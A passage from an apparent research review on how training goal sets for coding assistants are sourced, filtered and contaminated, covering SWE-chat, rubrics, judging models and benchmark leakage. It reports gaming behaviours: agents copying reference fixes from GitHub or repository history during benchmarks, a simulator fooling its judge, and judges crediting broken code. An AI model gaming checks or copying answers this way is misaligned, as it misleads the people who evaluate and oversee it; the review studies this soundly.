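| Split, with questions chosen to maximise the score | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

About two-thirds of the rise from 59.6 to 77.8 comes from changes in conversation length, and much less comes from the range of requests. Before the questions were added, every conversation had three messages. Afterwards, 445 still had three and the rest had four to six, whereas roughly three in ten of the JetBrains conversations in the target have at least eight.

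A score of 77.8 also suggests a closer match than there is. The same formula, applied to the three-row table above, gives a similarity of 76 for the original benchmark's request types, even though almost half of the probability is on the wrong request types.

Most kinds of request are still missing. The method can't yet generate and check general programming questions, planning, code review, refactoring, running commands, or debugging without a fix. Some of these gaps are fundamental because nobody knows how to verify a plan or a review automatically. Even among questions about the project, the method excludes those about why the developers chose a design, because no script can demonstrate the answer. Slinko and colleagues recommend reporting such requests as uncovered rather than adding versions that can't be checked.

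In a pilot with four models, splitting the requests roughly doubled the cost of solving a task but did not consistently change how often the models succeeded. Training on complete requests may therefore do less damage than the distance of 0.49 suggests. But the pilot doesn't test whether a model can find out what the user wants, which is the skill that training with latent goals is mainly for, because the messages in its conversations are fixed in advance and together contain every requirement.

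Matching how often users make each kind of request isn't always the right aim. The researchers point out that a selection that matches common behaviour leaves almost no rare requests, such as commands that could destroy data and reviews that look for security holes. They suggest testing these separately. A developer could also include them in training more often than users make them, since one mistake could do far more harm than a badly explained function.

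### Who is behind the public logs

Mining more logs adds goals, but also the peculiarities of the people who produced them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages, from 589 developers and 707 public repositories. Each developer had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves coding-agent sessions alongside the resulting code, and had agreed to share the logs publicly.

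SWE-chat's users are early adopters who work on open-source software, so companies' private code is missing. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. That repository also accounts for 61% of the messages in one group of similar requests, about problems with version-control records. Someone who mined SWE-chat without checking where the messages came from might conclude that programmers in general often need help with such records.

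Sessions that developers abandon are also missing, because the tool publishes a session's log only when the developer commits code. A language model rated the success of the sessions in SWE-chat at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. The goals from those sessions would be missing too, and they are the ones that assistants most need to practise.

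SWE-chat includes sessions that a repository alone would not reveal. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code, and the agent helped by explaining things, debugging or handling version control. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of messages, compared with 12.1% for writing new code.

The researchers' list of categories leaves out planning and running commands, which Slinko and colleagues found to be very common in the same collection. Some of the planning is probably among the 31.5% of messages labelled "other". So the choice of categories affects which gaps a developer can see.

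The best-known public logs of general chat are WildChat, described earlier, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out different chatbots. Many of those visitors presumably wanted to see what the models could do rather than get help with a practical task such as a tax return.

WildChat can be a misleading stand-in for Claude's traffic, as Anthropic found when it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations in spring 2026. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each of roughly 250,000 conversations. They could see only the resulting categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves, so they tried their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's lean towards casual and creative use.

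In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and office products on weekdays and just under half at weekends. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), and about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work.

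Claude's users aren't typical either. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of the 9,700 users in a survey for the same report. That is roughly their share of Claude's usage, but these jobs account for only 4% of US employment. Women made up only 12% of the sample. Even after accounting for occupation, they delegated whole tasks less often than men did and went back and forth with Claude more. A user simulator trained on such logs would mostly learn to behave like the men. The report excluded infrequent users, and some people were probably more willing than others to respond, so Claude's users as a whole may be less skewed than the sample.

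Some countries are also underrepresented. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Indonesia's share of Claude use was 0.36 times what would be expected from its population, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. Coding accounted for over half of the use in India, but about a third worldwide. A goal set drawn from these logs would contain few goals from India for its population, and most of those would come from programmers. Giving Indian users more weight would add more programming tasks, and the goals of Indians who don't yet use Claude would still be missing.

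OpenAI's newest large study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), covers a much narrower group, 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. It analysed over half a million of their messages about science. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Academics may well appear in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M too, but Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* notes that neither collection is specific to research tools. Ai2 therefore released more than 250,000 queries from its own science tools, along with records of what the researchers clicked on.

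Ai2 also points out that the AI companies publish only summaries of their usage data. Outside developers can use these summaries to see that a goal set has too few reports and explanations, but the summaries don't include the missing goals themselves. Privacy commitments prevent even the companies from training on much of their business usage data.

One way to fill this gap is to write requests on behalf of the missing users. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) words 31 of its 80 coding tasks as requests from a product manager, a tester or someone in operations, and the other 49 as requests from a developer or an algorithm engineer. This at least exposes an assistant to requests that describe software by what it does for customers. But the requests are role-played, so they reflect what the benchmark's makers think a product manager would say.

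### Requests that nobody makes

People rarely ask an assistant for things they expect it to get wrong. If p(g) is how often people have a goal and a(g) is the chance that someone with that goal asks an assistant for help, then the goal's frequency in a chat log is proportional to p(g) × a(g). For example, suppose scientists want help with data analysis and with planning experiments equally often, but ask for the first 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Data analysis will then appear in the log eight times as often as planning. Collecting more logs won't correct this, because they don't record the requests people decided not to make.

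Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary in Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use Claude most where AI already performs well, and less on the problems they consider hardest. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the fifth of research tasks that AI should be best at received two to four times as much use as the time scientists spend on them would suggest, and the bottom fifth received almost none.

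EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude's ordinary products and 48.1% in Claude Code, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists in the accompanying survey said coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

Low expectations are only part of the explanation. Most physical tasks fall in the bottom fifth, and a chatbot can't do things like move a sample from one freezer to another. Scientists may also prefer to come up with ideas themselves because they enjoy it. But Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

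Managers show a similar pattern. They made up 23% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude for other kinds of work. When it asked people what AI would never be able to do, many mentioned judgement and understanding context. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. A goal set mined from these conversations would include plenty of emails and spreadsheets from managers but little about, for example, handling two employees who refuse to work together.

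However, high stakes alone evidently don't stop people from delegating tasks to AI. A Stanford group in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers found that more than half of Claude conversations involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier work had suggested that people mostly delegate tasks where little is at stake.

Experience may change what people ask for. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. They may have learned what is worth asking, in which case newcomers have useful goals that they don't bring to Claude. Alternatively, people with valuable work that suits Claude may be more likely to keep using it.

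Code repositories complement conversations because most of the issues in SWE-bench are requests from one person to another, so the people who wrote them had no reason to leave out things that an AI model would find difficult. But repositories are missing requests too. Users may not report a bug if they think the maintainers will ignore it, and a change that nobody had time to make never becomes a task with a gold patch.

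### When the mixture changes

People become more likely to ask for help with a task as assistants get better at it. In the example above, suppose a new model is good at planning experiments, and scientists ask for help with this 60% of the time instead of 10%. Experiment planning would rise from 11% to 43% of the two kinds of request, even though the scientists want the same things as before. An assistant trained on the old log would have had little practice at a task that is now common.

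The use of coding agents has changed quickly. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% by September. The share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April, to 59.4% in the September version. Some of both increases may come from new participants rather than changing habits, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. But users interrupted the agent, corrected it or complained at about the same rate throughout, according to Baumann and colleagues, so older logs may still be a reasonable guide to how people react to mistakes.

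Users also move their work between products. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks in Claude's chat app fell from 24% to 19% of its traffic in the three months to February 2026, while users were moving their coding from the app to other ways of using Claude. A developer who mined only the chat app could wrongly conclude that people were losing interest in coding.

The same goal can leave a very different record in a chat than in Claude Code. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that did so had only one user message. Goals mined from the chats would come with plenty of information about what the user liked and disliked, but the Claude Code sessions would supply a request and a finished article, with little evidence of whether the user was happy with it.

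Even the week of collection affects how common each kind of request is. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common in Claude conversations as on an average day in May. A goal set collected that week would contain far too many tax returns to represent the rest of the year, and one collected in May would contain too few to represent April.

Slinko and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the date with any measured mixture of requests. Shi and colleagues propose sampling new sessions periodically and rebuilding the tasks from them. This takes a lot of work because their software has to reconstruct each user's files and working environment as they were before the session began. From the original 20,000 sessions, they selected 300 candidates that matched the overall mixture of requests, then reduced these to 129 tasks, partly by choosing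 ones that would show differences between agents.

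## Does filtering favour goals that are easy to specify and check?

Some goals are missing from a goal set even though somebody typed them and a log or repository kept them, because the developer threw them out. Three common filters depend on the goal itself. The request has to be clear, software has to be able to check the result, and the task has to be neither too easy nor impossible for the model in training. Suppose the maintainer of the bank-statement library makes five requests in a week:

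| Request | Likely fate |
|---|---|
| Amounts like (£250.00) crash the import | Survives |
| The import code is a mess, sort it out | Fails the clarity filter |
| Should we store amounts as decimals or as whole pence? | Has no test that could check the answer |
| Fix the spelling of "recieved" in an error message | Too easy |
| Read scanned statements from any bank | Too hard, because the model never succeeds |

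An assistant trained on what remains after filtering would get plenty of practice at fixing well-described faults but none at the other four kinds of work. How much this matters depends on how well skill at fixing faults transfers to that other work.

### Requests that arrive complete

Developers have a good reason to discard unclear requests, since the hidden tests may check for things the user never mentioned. But an assistant trained only on complete requests is never rewarded for asking a question, so it would probably learn to start work immediately.

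In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured how much more complete benchmark requests are than real ones. They took the first message from each of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging, and removed those the user hadn't written, leaving 718. They used GPT-5.4 to label the kinds of information in these messages and in 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

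| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix: software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New feature: why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |

In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added at most a link, a date or some other extra, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The 88% figure may be somewhat too high, because 523 of the removed messages were plans that Claude Code wrote in its planning mode. Those plans are presumably detailed, so agents receive full instructions more often than the 718 messages suggest.

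The researchers then made sparse versions of the benchmark tasks. A model sorted the sentences of each description into the categories above and rewrote them in the casual, imperative style of SWE-chat, leaving code and error messages unchanged. This let the researchers include or omit any category while keeping the same repository, gold patch and tests. One Django task became a single sentence asking for a "skip-checks" option on a particular command. In the final benchmark, 278 tasks contain only a problem statement and 103 also include extra information, in roughly the proportions found in SWE-chat.

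To compare every combination, the researchers needed tasks that already contained every category, and only 302 of the 1,229 did. Another 101, all bug fixes, lacked only environment details, which the researchers could look up. Quality checks removed 22 of these 403, leaving 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 features).

| | Selected (381) | Excluded (848) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro from the original description | 53.9% | 63.0% |
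| Lines changed by the gold patch, mean | 134 | 94 |
| Lines changed by the gold patch, median | 62 | 38 |
| Effective number of repositories | 13.9 | 11.0 |

The last row shows how many equally represented repositories would give the same spread. Kim, Gwon and colleagues conclude that their selection didn't favour easy or small tasks, and the table supports this. But they selected for complete descriptions, and the table doesn't compare how well specified the two groups were. A task was ineligible if the original author never said what should happen instead, so the sparse requests in the benchmark were all originally complete.

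All seven models tested solved fewer tasks from the sparse versions. Solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for features (3.7 points). MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the ranking.

The researchers tested four of the models while removing one kind of information at a time. Changing the style alone made no consistent difference. Removing the extras, the environment and the steps to reproduce a bug lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and removing the statement of the correct behaviour lowered them by a further 8.0. For features, removing the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

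These falls are modest given how much text was removed, so agents can evidently infer a lot from the code. However, the falls are an uncertain measure of how badly agents serve terse users. The hidden tests stay the same when the request is shortened, so an agent can fail for choosing a behaviour that the author of the short request might have accepted. On the other hand, agents working on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks still received a list, where one existed, of the function names and inputs that the tests expect, which ordinary users don't supply. The seven models also didn't include the strongest available.

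### When the agent can ask

RealSWE's agents had nobody to ask, but *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a simulated user. GPT-4o shortened all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing many code snippets and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, who had the full issue and knew which files needed changing. The models mostly started coding without interacting unless the prompt told them to interact. When the prompt required interaction, every model did significantly better than with the short issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

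Asking questions is only useful if the agent can tell when it needs to. When the researchers merely encouraged questions, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could reliably tell short issues from full ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Qwen 3 Coder would ask which files to change and then search the project for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine. Training on thousands of complete SWE-bench-style tasks might produce this behaviour, but the researchers didn't examine the model's training. These models are well over a year old.

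In the more recent *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) adapted 75 tasks from three benchmarks to use a less forthcoming simulated user. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each round, and adds requirements one at a time. They modelled it on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a senior developer who writes short messages and cares about details. Each task keeps its original verifier.

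| Agent | Solved, full request | Solved, gradual requests | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

Sonnet 4.6's drop is about two of the 75 tasks and could easily be chance, but Opus 4.8's drop of 18 probably isn't. When Slinko and colleagues only split requests into fixed messages, success didn't consistently fall, so the harder part may be dealing with a user who reacts to the work.

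GPT-5.5 sorted the causes of 287 failed attempts by the agents. Technical mistakes and requirements that the agent was given but forgot each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions about what the user wanted made up only 14%. The simulator caused another 12% by never mentioning the requirement. So if training on complete requests leaves a gap, it may have more to do with keeping track of requirements that arrive late than with asking questions.

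Research on vague requests also relies on tasks with clear goals. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided issues that were already vague, because without a reliable full version they couldn't check whether the agent had found out the right information. *SWE-Together* (2026), which turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks, works best when the user's goals are clearly defined and covers few open-ended ones.

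### Does training on incomplete requests help?

These experiments test finished models, so they don't show that filtered training sets made the models reluctant to ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, attributes the agents' inefficient questioning to a lack of simulated users in training, but does not test this explanation.

Some training experiments suggest that models can learn to ask clarifying questions when the questions themselves are rewarded. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write questions about incomplete software tasks, rewarding those that were relevant and that a user could answer. A coding agent that used its questions solved 36.8% of the tasks, about the same as with questions from GPT-5, though the small model asked 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. *SpeakRL* (2025) also found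 that rewarding clarifying questions raised task success and shortened conversations.

Exposing an assistant to incomplete information may not be enough. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained small models as customer-service agents. In some training runs, the software replaced up to 40% of the sentences in the simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]", without notifying the simulated customer. The table gives a four-billion-parameter model's success rates on retail tasks.

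| Trained with | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% missing |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training with gaps did not make the agent better at handling gaps and probably made it worse with complete replies. On a second set of tasks, about booking restaurants and trains, a prompt made agents ask questions five times as often after a gap but did not clearly improve their success.

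Bao and colleagues think the problem comes from how RL assigns credit. Their standard algorithm credits every turn in a conversation equally, so asking for a missing date gets the same credit as repeating a failed search in that conversation. They had the agent write down what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried. The algorithm then compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, this raised the success rate of a smaller model, trained and tested with gaps, from 72.0% to 76.8%, although some of the gain may come from a short round of supervised fine-tuning that only the new method received. The study concerns lost replies rather than vague requests, and nobody has repeated it for coding. Still, it suggests that turning off the clarity filter might not be enough to fix the problem.

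### What the tests leave out

The verifier filter removes explanations, plans and design advice altogether. It also removes parts of the goals it keeps. Someone who asks for a bug fix usually wants code that colleagues can read and that fits the rest of the project, but the tests check only what the code does. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, names good documentation as an example of a goal that is hard to score automatically.

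To measure how much this matters, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, and they weren't told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

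After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than they did on the tests, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't really fix the problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as stylistic ones. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. OpenAI's audits found many more unfair rejections, but OpenAI had chosen to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing.

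Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so a model can improve in ways that these tests don't measure.

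The worry for training is that a patch a maintainer would reject earns the same reward, r = 1, as one they would accept, so RL doesn't favour the better patch. This follows from the reward, but METR's study doesn't show how large the effect is, because it involved no training.

A verifier filter can miss a whole kind of goal, such as making code faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. Only one fix in nine came with a performance test. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the added tests also passed on the old code, so a pipeline that requires a fail-to-pass test would probably discard those fixes. Some would not be worth keeping anyway. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse.

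That also makes it risky to use a merge as the verifier. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from agents and found that merging depends on how a project works as well as on the quality of the change. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers code for setting up servers and networks, found that projects merged openly AI-written changes less often than human ones. It found no such difference when the contributor hadn't disclosed the AI's involvement. Reviewers may be stricter with work they know is an AI's, or people may supervise the undisclosed work more closely.

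Accepted code can also turn out to be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same repositories. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merged changes as for people's.

### Neither too easy nor impossible

Poolside and Reflection remove tasks that a model always solves, because such tasks teach it nothing about getting the right answer. But people often ask for small things, and an assistant that practises only on demanding tasks might come to treat a spelling correction as the start of a big project. Raghavendra and colleagues found that even the strongest models tended to do more than the user had asked for, though nobody has shown that this filter is the cause.

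Discarding tasks that every attempt fails can remove vague requests by accident. Suppose a request has ten equally plausible readings, the tests accept only one, and the assistant has no user to ask. Even a perfect programmer would succeed only 10% of the time. Eight attempts would all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the developer would then discard the task as impossible. If the developer included a user who could answer questions, attempts that asked would succeed and those that guessed would mostly fail, so the task could pass the filter and RL could use the difference to teach the assistant to ask.

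Truly impossible tasks are also useful in training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that ordinary RL on maths problems made models more likely to confidently answer problems that have no answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, and teaching the models to recognise them, largely countered this with little loss of accuracy. When 50% were unanswerable, performance on ordinary problems could get worse. This is the most direct evidence that leaving out a kind of problem can change how an assistant behaves. But the evidence comes from maths, where admitting that a problem can't be solved is enough. An assistant given a vague coding request should usually find out more instead of giving up.

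### The case for filtering

It may be better to discard a goal than to train on it with a bad reward, because the bad reward makes the assistant worse each time the goal comes up, while leaving the goal out changes the assistant little. Suppose a developer keeps the question about decimals and whole pence and has a model judge the answers. If the judge approves 90% of long, confident answers and 70% of short ones that admit a doubt, whether or not they are correct, RL will teach the assistant to sound sure.

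Skills learned on complete, checkable tasks also carry over to some extent to tasks with missing or gradually revealed information. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only with complete replies gained 7.2 points when tested with complete replies and 9.2 when many sentences were missing. In SWE-Interact, the two agents that did best when given full requests also did best when the requests were revealed gradually. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on complete, checkable tasks first.

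This argument is weaker for preferences that the reward ignores. Training an assistant to pass tests can make it a better programmer, which will help it write maintainable code, but doesn't encourage it to do so. The developer needs to score maintainability somehow to encourage that.

### Rubrics and judging models

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that software or a judging model checks one by one. It can cover goals that tests don't. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks with rubrics written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours.

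Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or run the agent's own tests on the old code to make sure that they fail there. Where a good solution might use different names, a model adapts the hidden tests to fit it. A judging model assesses readability and style. Criteria that would stop a maintainer from merging the change are blockers. If xᵢ is 1 when a patch meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight, the score is in effect

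S = 0 if any blocker fails, and Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ otherwise.

In one task, the agent has to write a helper that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch. The criticism is fair, though other maintainers might have accepted the patch. METR's reviewers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a rubric may reflect one person's taste.

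Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds more criteria that a request implies but doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding flaws in the merged changes. Developers who mine merged changes usually treat them as correct.

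Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are harder to check than tests, because reviewers must decide whether better solutions score higher as well as whether correct ones pass. Task authors and Cognition's agent, Devin, tried to get high scores for bad solutions, and the task authors also tried to write valid solutions that the rubric would reject. Cognition says this led to 81% fewer errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, but it uses the figure in one place for wrong solutions that pass and in another for both those and valid solutions that fail.

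Maintainers can't do this for a training set. At 40 hours each, 30,000 tasks would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work. A developer would have to let models write most of the rubrics, and would use them for training, whereas FrontierCode uses its rubrics for a benchmark. A lenient criterion adds a few undeserved points to a benchmark score, but in training the assistant can learn to exploit it. Gul and colleagues' user simulator learned to fool a fixed judge of naturalness in only 75 training steps.

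SWE-Interact illustrates how lenient such a judge can be. GPT-5.5 wrote a list of sub-goals for each task, and Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the agent had addressed them. By the end, the judge had credited three of the five agents with more than 90% of the sub-goals on average, yet their final code passed the original checks only 19% to 27% of the time. Some of this gap is to be expected, since an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements meets all ten only 35% of the time. But Raghavendra and colleagues also found code that failed even though the judge had credited it with every sub-goal. If the judge's score had been used as a training reward, code that didn't work would have received close to the full reward.

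Judged rewards can still be useful. The assistants that Suh and colleagues trained with judging models improved on real users' requests for creative writing and editing, which have no tests. For code, a developer can limit the harm from judged rewards by requiring patches to pass the tests, as FrontierCode does, so that a well-presented patch earns nothing if it fails. Design advice has no tests, so its whole reward would depend on the judge.

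## What happens when training goals and test tasks share a source?

Developers usually judge a trained assistant by its score on a benchmark, and many benchmarks come from the same repositories and chat logs as the goal sets. When training data overlaps with the test tasks, which researchers call contamination, the assistant can remember an answer instead of working it out. Reinforcement learning can cause this even if the assistant never sees the gold patch. If the bank-statement task is in both sets, the assistant attempts it repeatedly in training, which rewards the attempts that pass the hidden tests, so it has already practised the answer when it takes the benchmark.

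*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination has worsened sharply within a month, even in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned.

### How the answers get in

The simplest way for training goals and test tasks to overlap is to come from the same repository. SWE-bench's tasks come from twelve popular Python projects, so anyone else who mines popular Python projects will find many of the same pull requests. Before any RL, language models are also trained on large amounts of public code, and that data can include a test task's finished fix and the discussion around it.

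Models can also learn what a test requires from release notes, which list what changed in each version of a program. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests unfairly required a new parameter called edit_only, which the request never explicitly mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model passed because it had this information about a later version of Django.

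A model's knowledge of Django's release notes is useful to people who use Django. But the model's score is a misleading guide to how it would do on a company's private project, which has no public release notes for it to remember.

The assistant's copy of the repository can also contain the fix. Developers build a task by rewinding the project to just before the change, but the copy may still include the later history. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that this happened first with SWE-bench and then with SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

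An agent with internet access can also look up the fix. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised benchmark removes the later history, blocks the internet and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. This stops an agent from finding the answer during the test, but the agent could still remember it from training.

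Conversations used for training can include benchmark questions, because researchers often test chatbots by pasting those questions in. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the models' first year. In 90 of them, the researchers had used ChatGPT's website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what people typed. They entered about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, in some cases with the correct answers. That is an estimate of what OpenAI could have used for training, and nobody outside the company knows how much it did use.

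Pasted questions are hard to filter out because people surround them with instructions, shorten them or change the wording. They also make poor goals. If a researcher pastes a school maths problem to see whether the model can solve it, a goal-mining pipeline will probably record that the user wants help with school maths.

### What models remember

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the request, the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns per task to try to draw out what the other model remembered. A judging model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

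All three models reproduced gold patches or task text for some tasks. Given a fragment of one Django request, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, a check for a missing username or password. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including the file, the function and the word-for-word text of a comment in the code. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the request and the corrected rule for valid usernames.

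OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall, so the probe doesn't show how much contamination raised the models' scores. A model might recite a patch under persistent questioning but not use it when solving the task. It might also have learned something useful from a patch it can't recite.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no complete gold patch. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of the broken tasks described earlier.

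Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect on scores. They first showed models each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece, without access to the code, and had people judge whether the models supplied details they hadn't been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced part of the actual patch or tests. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django could sometimes guess from the issue.

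The researchers then disguised the repositories. Their software reworded the requests, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, all without changing what the programs did. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The table shows how many tasks the models solved.

| Model | Original | Only the request reworded | Only the names changed | Everything changed |
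|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

Rewording the request made little difference, while changing the names lowered the first three models' scores by 6 to 7 points. The models seem to benefit more from knowing where things are in the project than from remembering the text of a particular issue. In the two models whose behaviour the researchers broke down, exploring the code accounted for more than 80% of the additional steps.

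However, odd names might make any project harder to understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise alone doesn't make tasks harder, but the model solved only 19 tasks each way. If the disguise had reduced that number by a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

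### Chats on both sides

Something similar happens with chat logs. WildBench's creators built it from 2,004 WildChat conversations. Naous and colleagues removed those conversations from WildChat before training their user simulators on the rest. But a user with a conversation in WildBench may have had dozens of others, on the same subjects and in the same style, that stayed in the training data.

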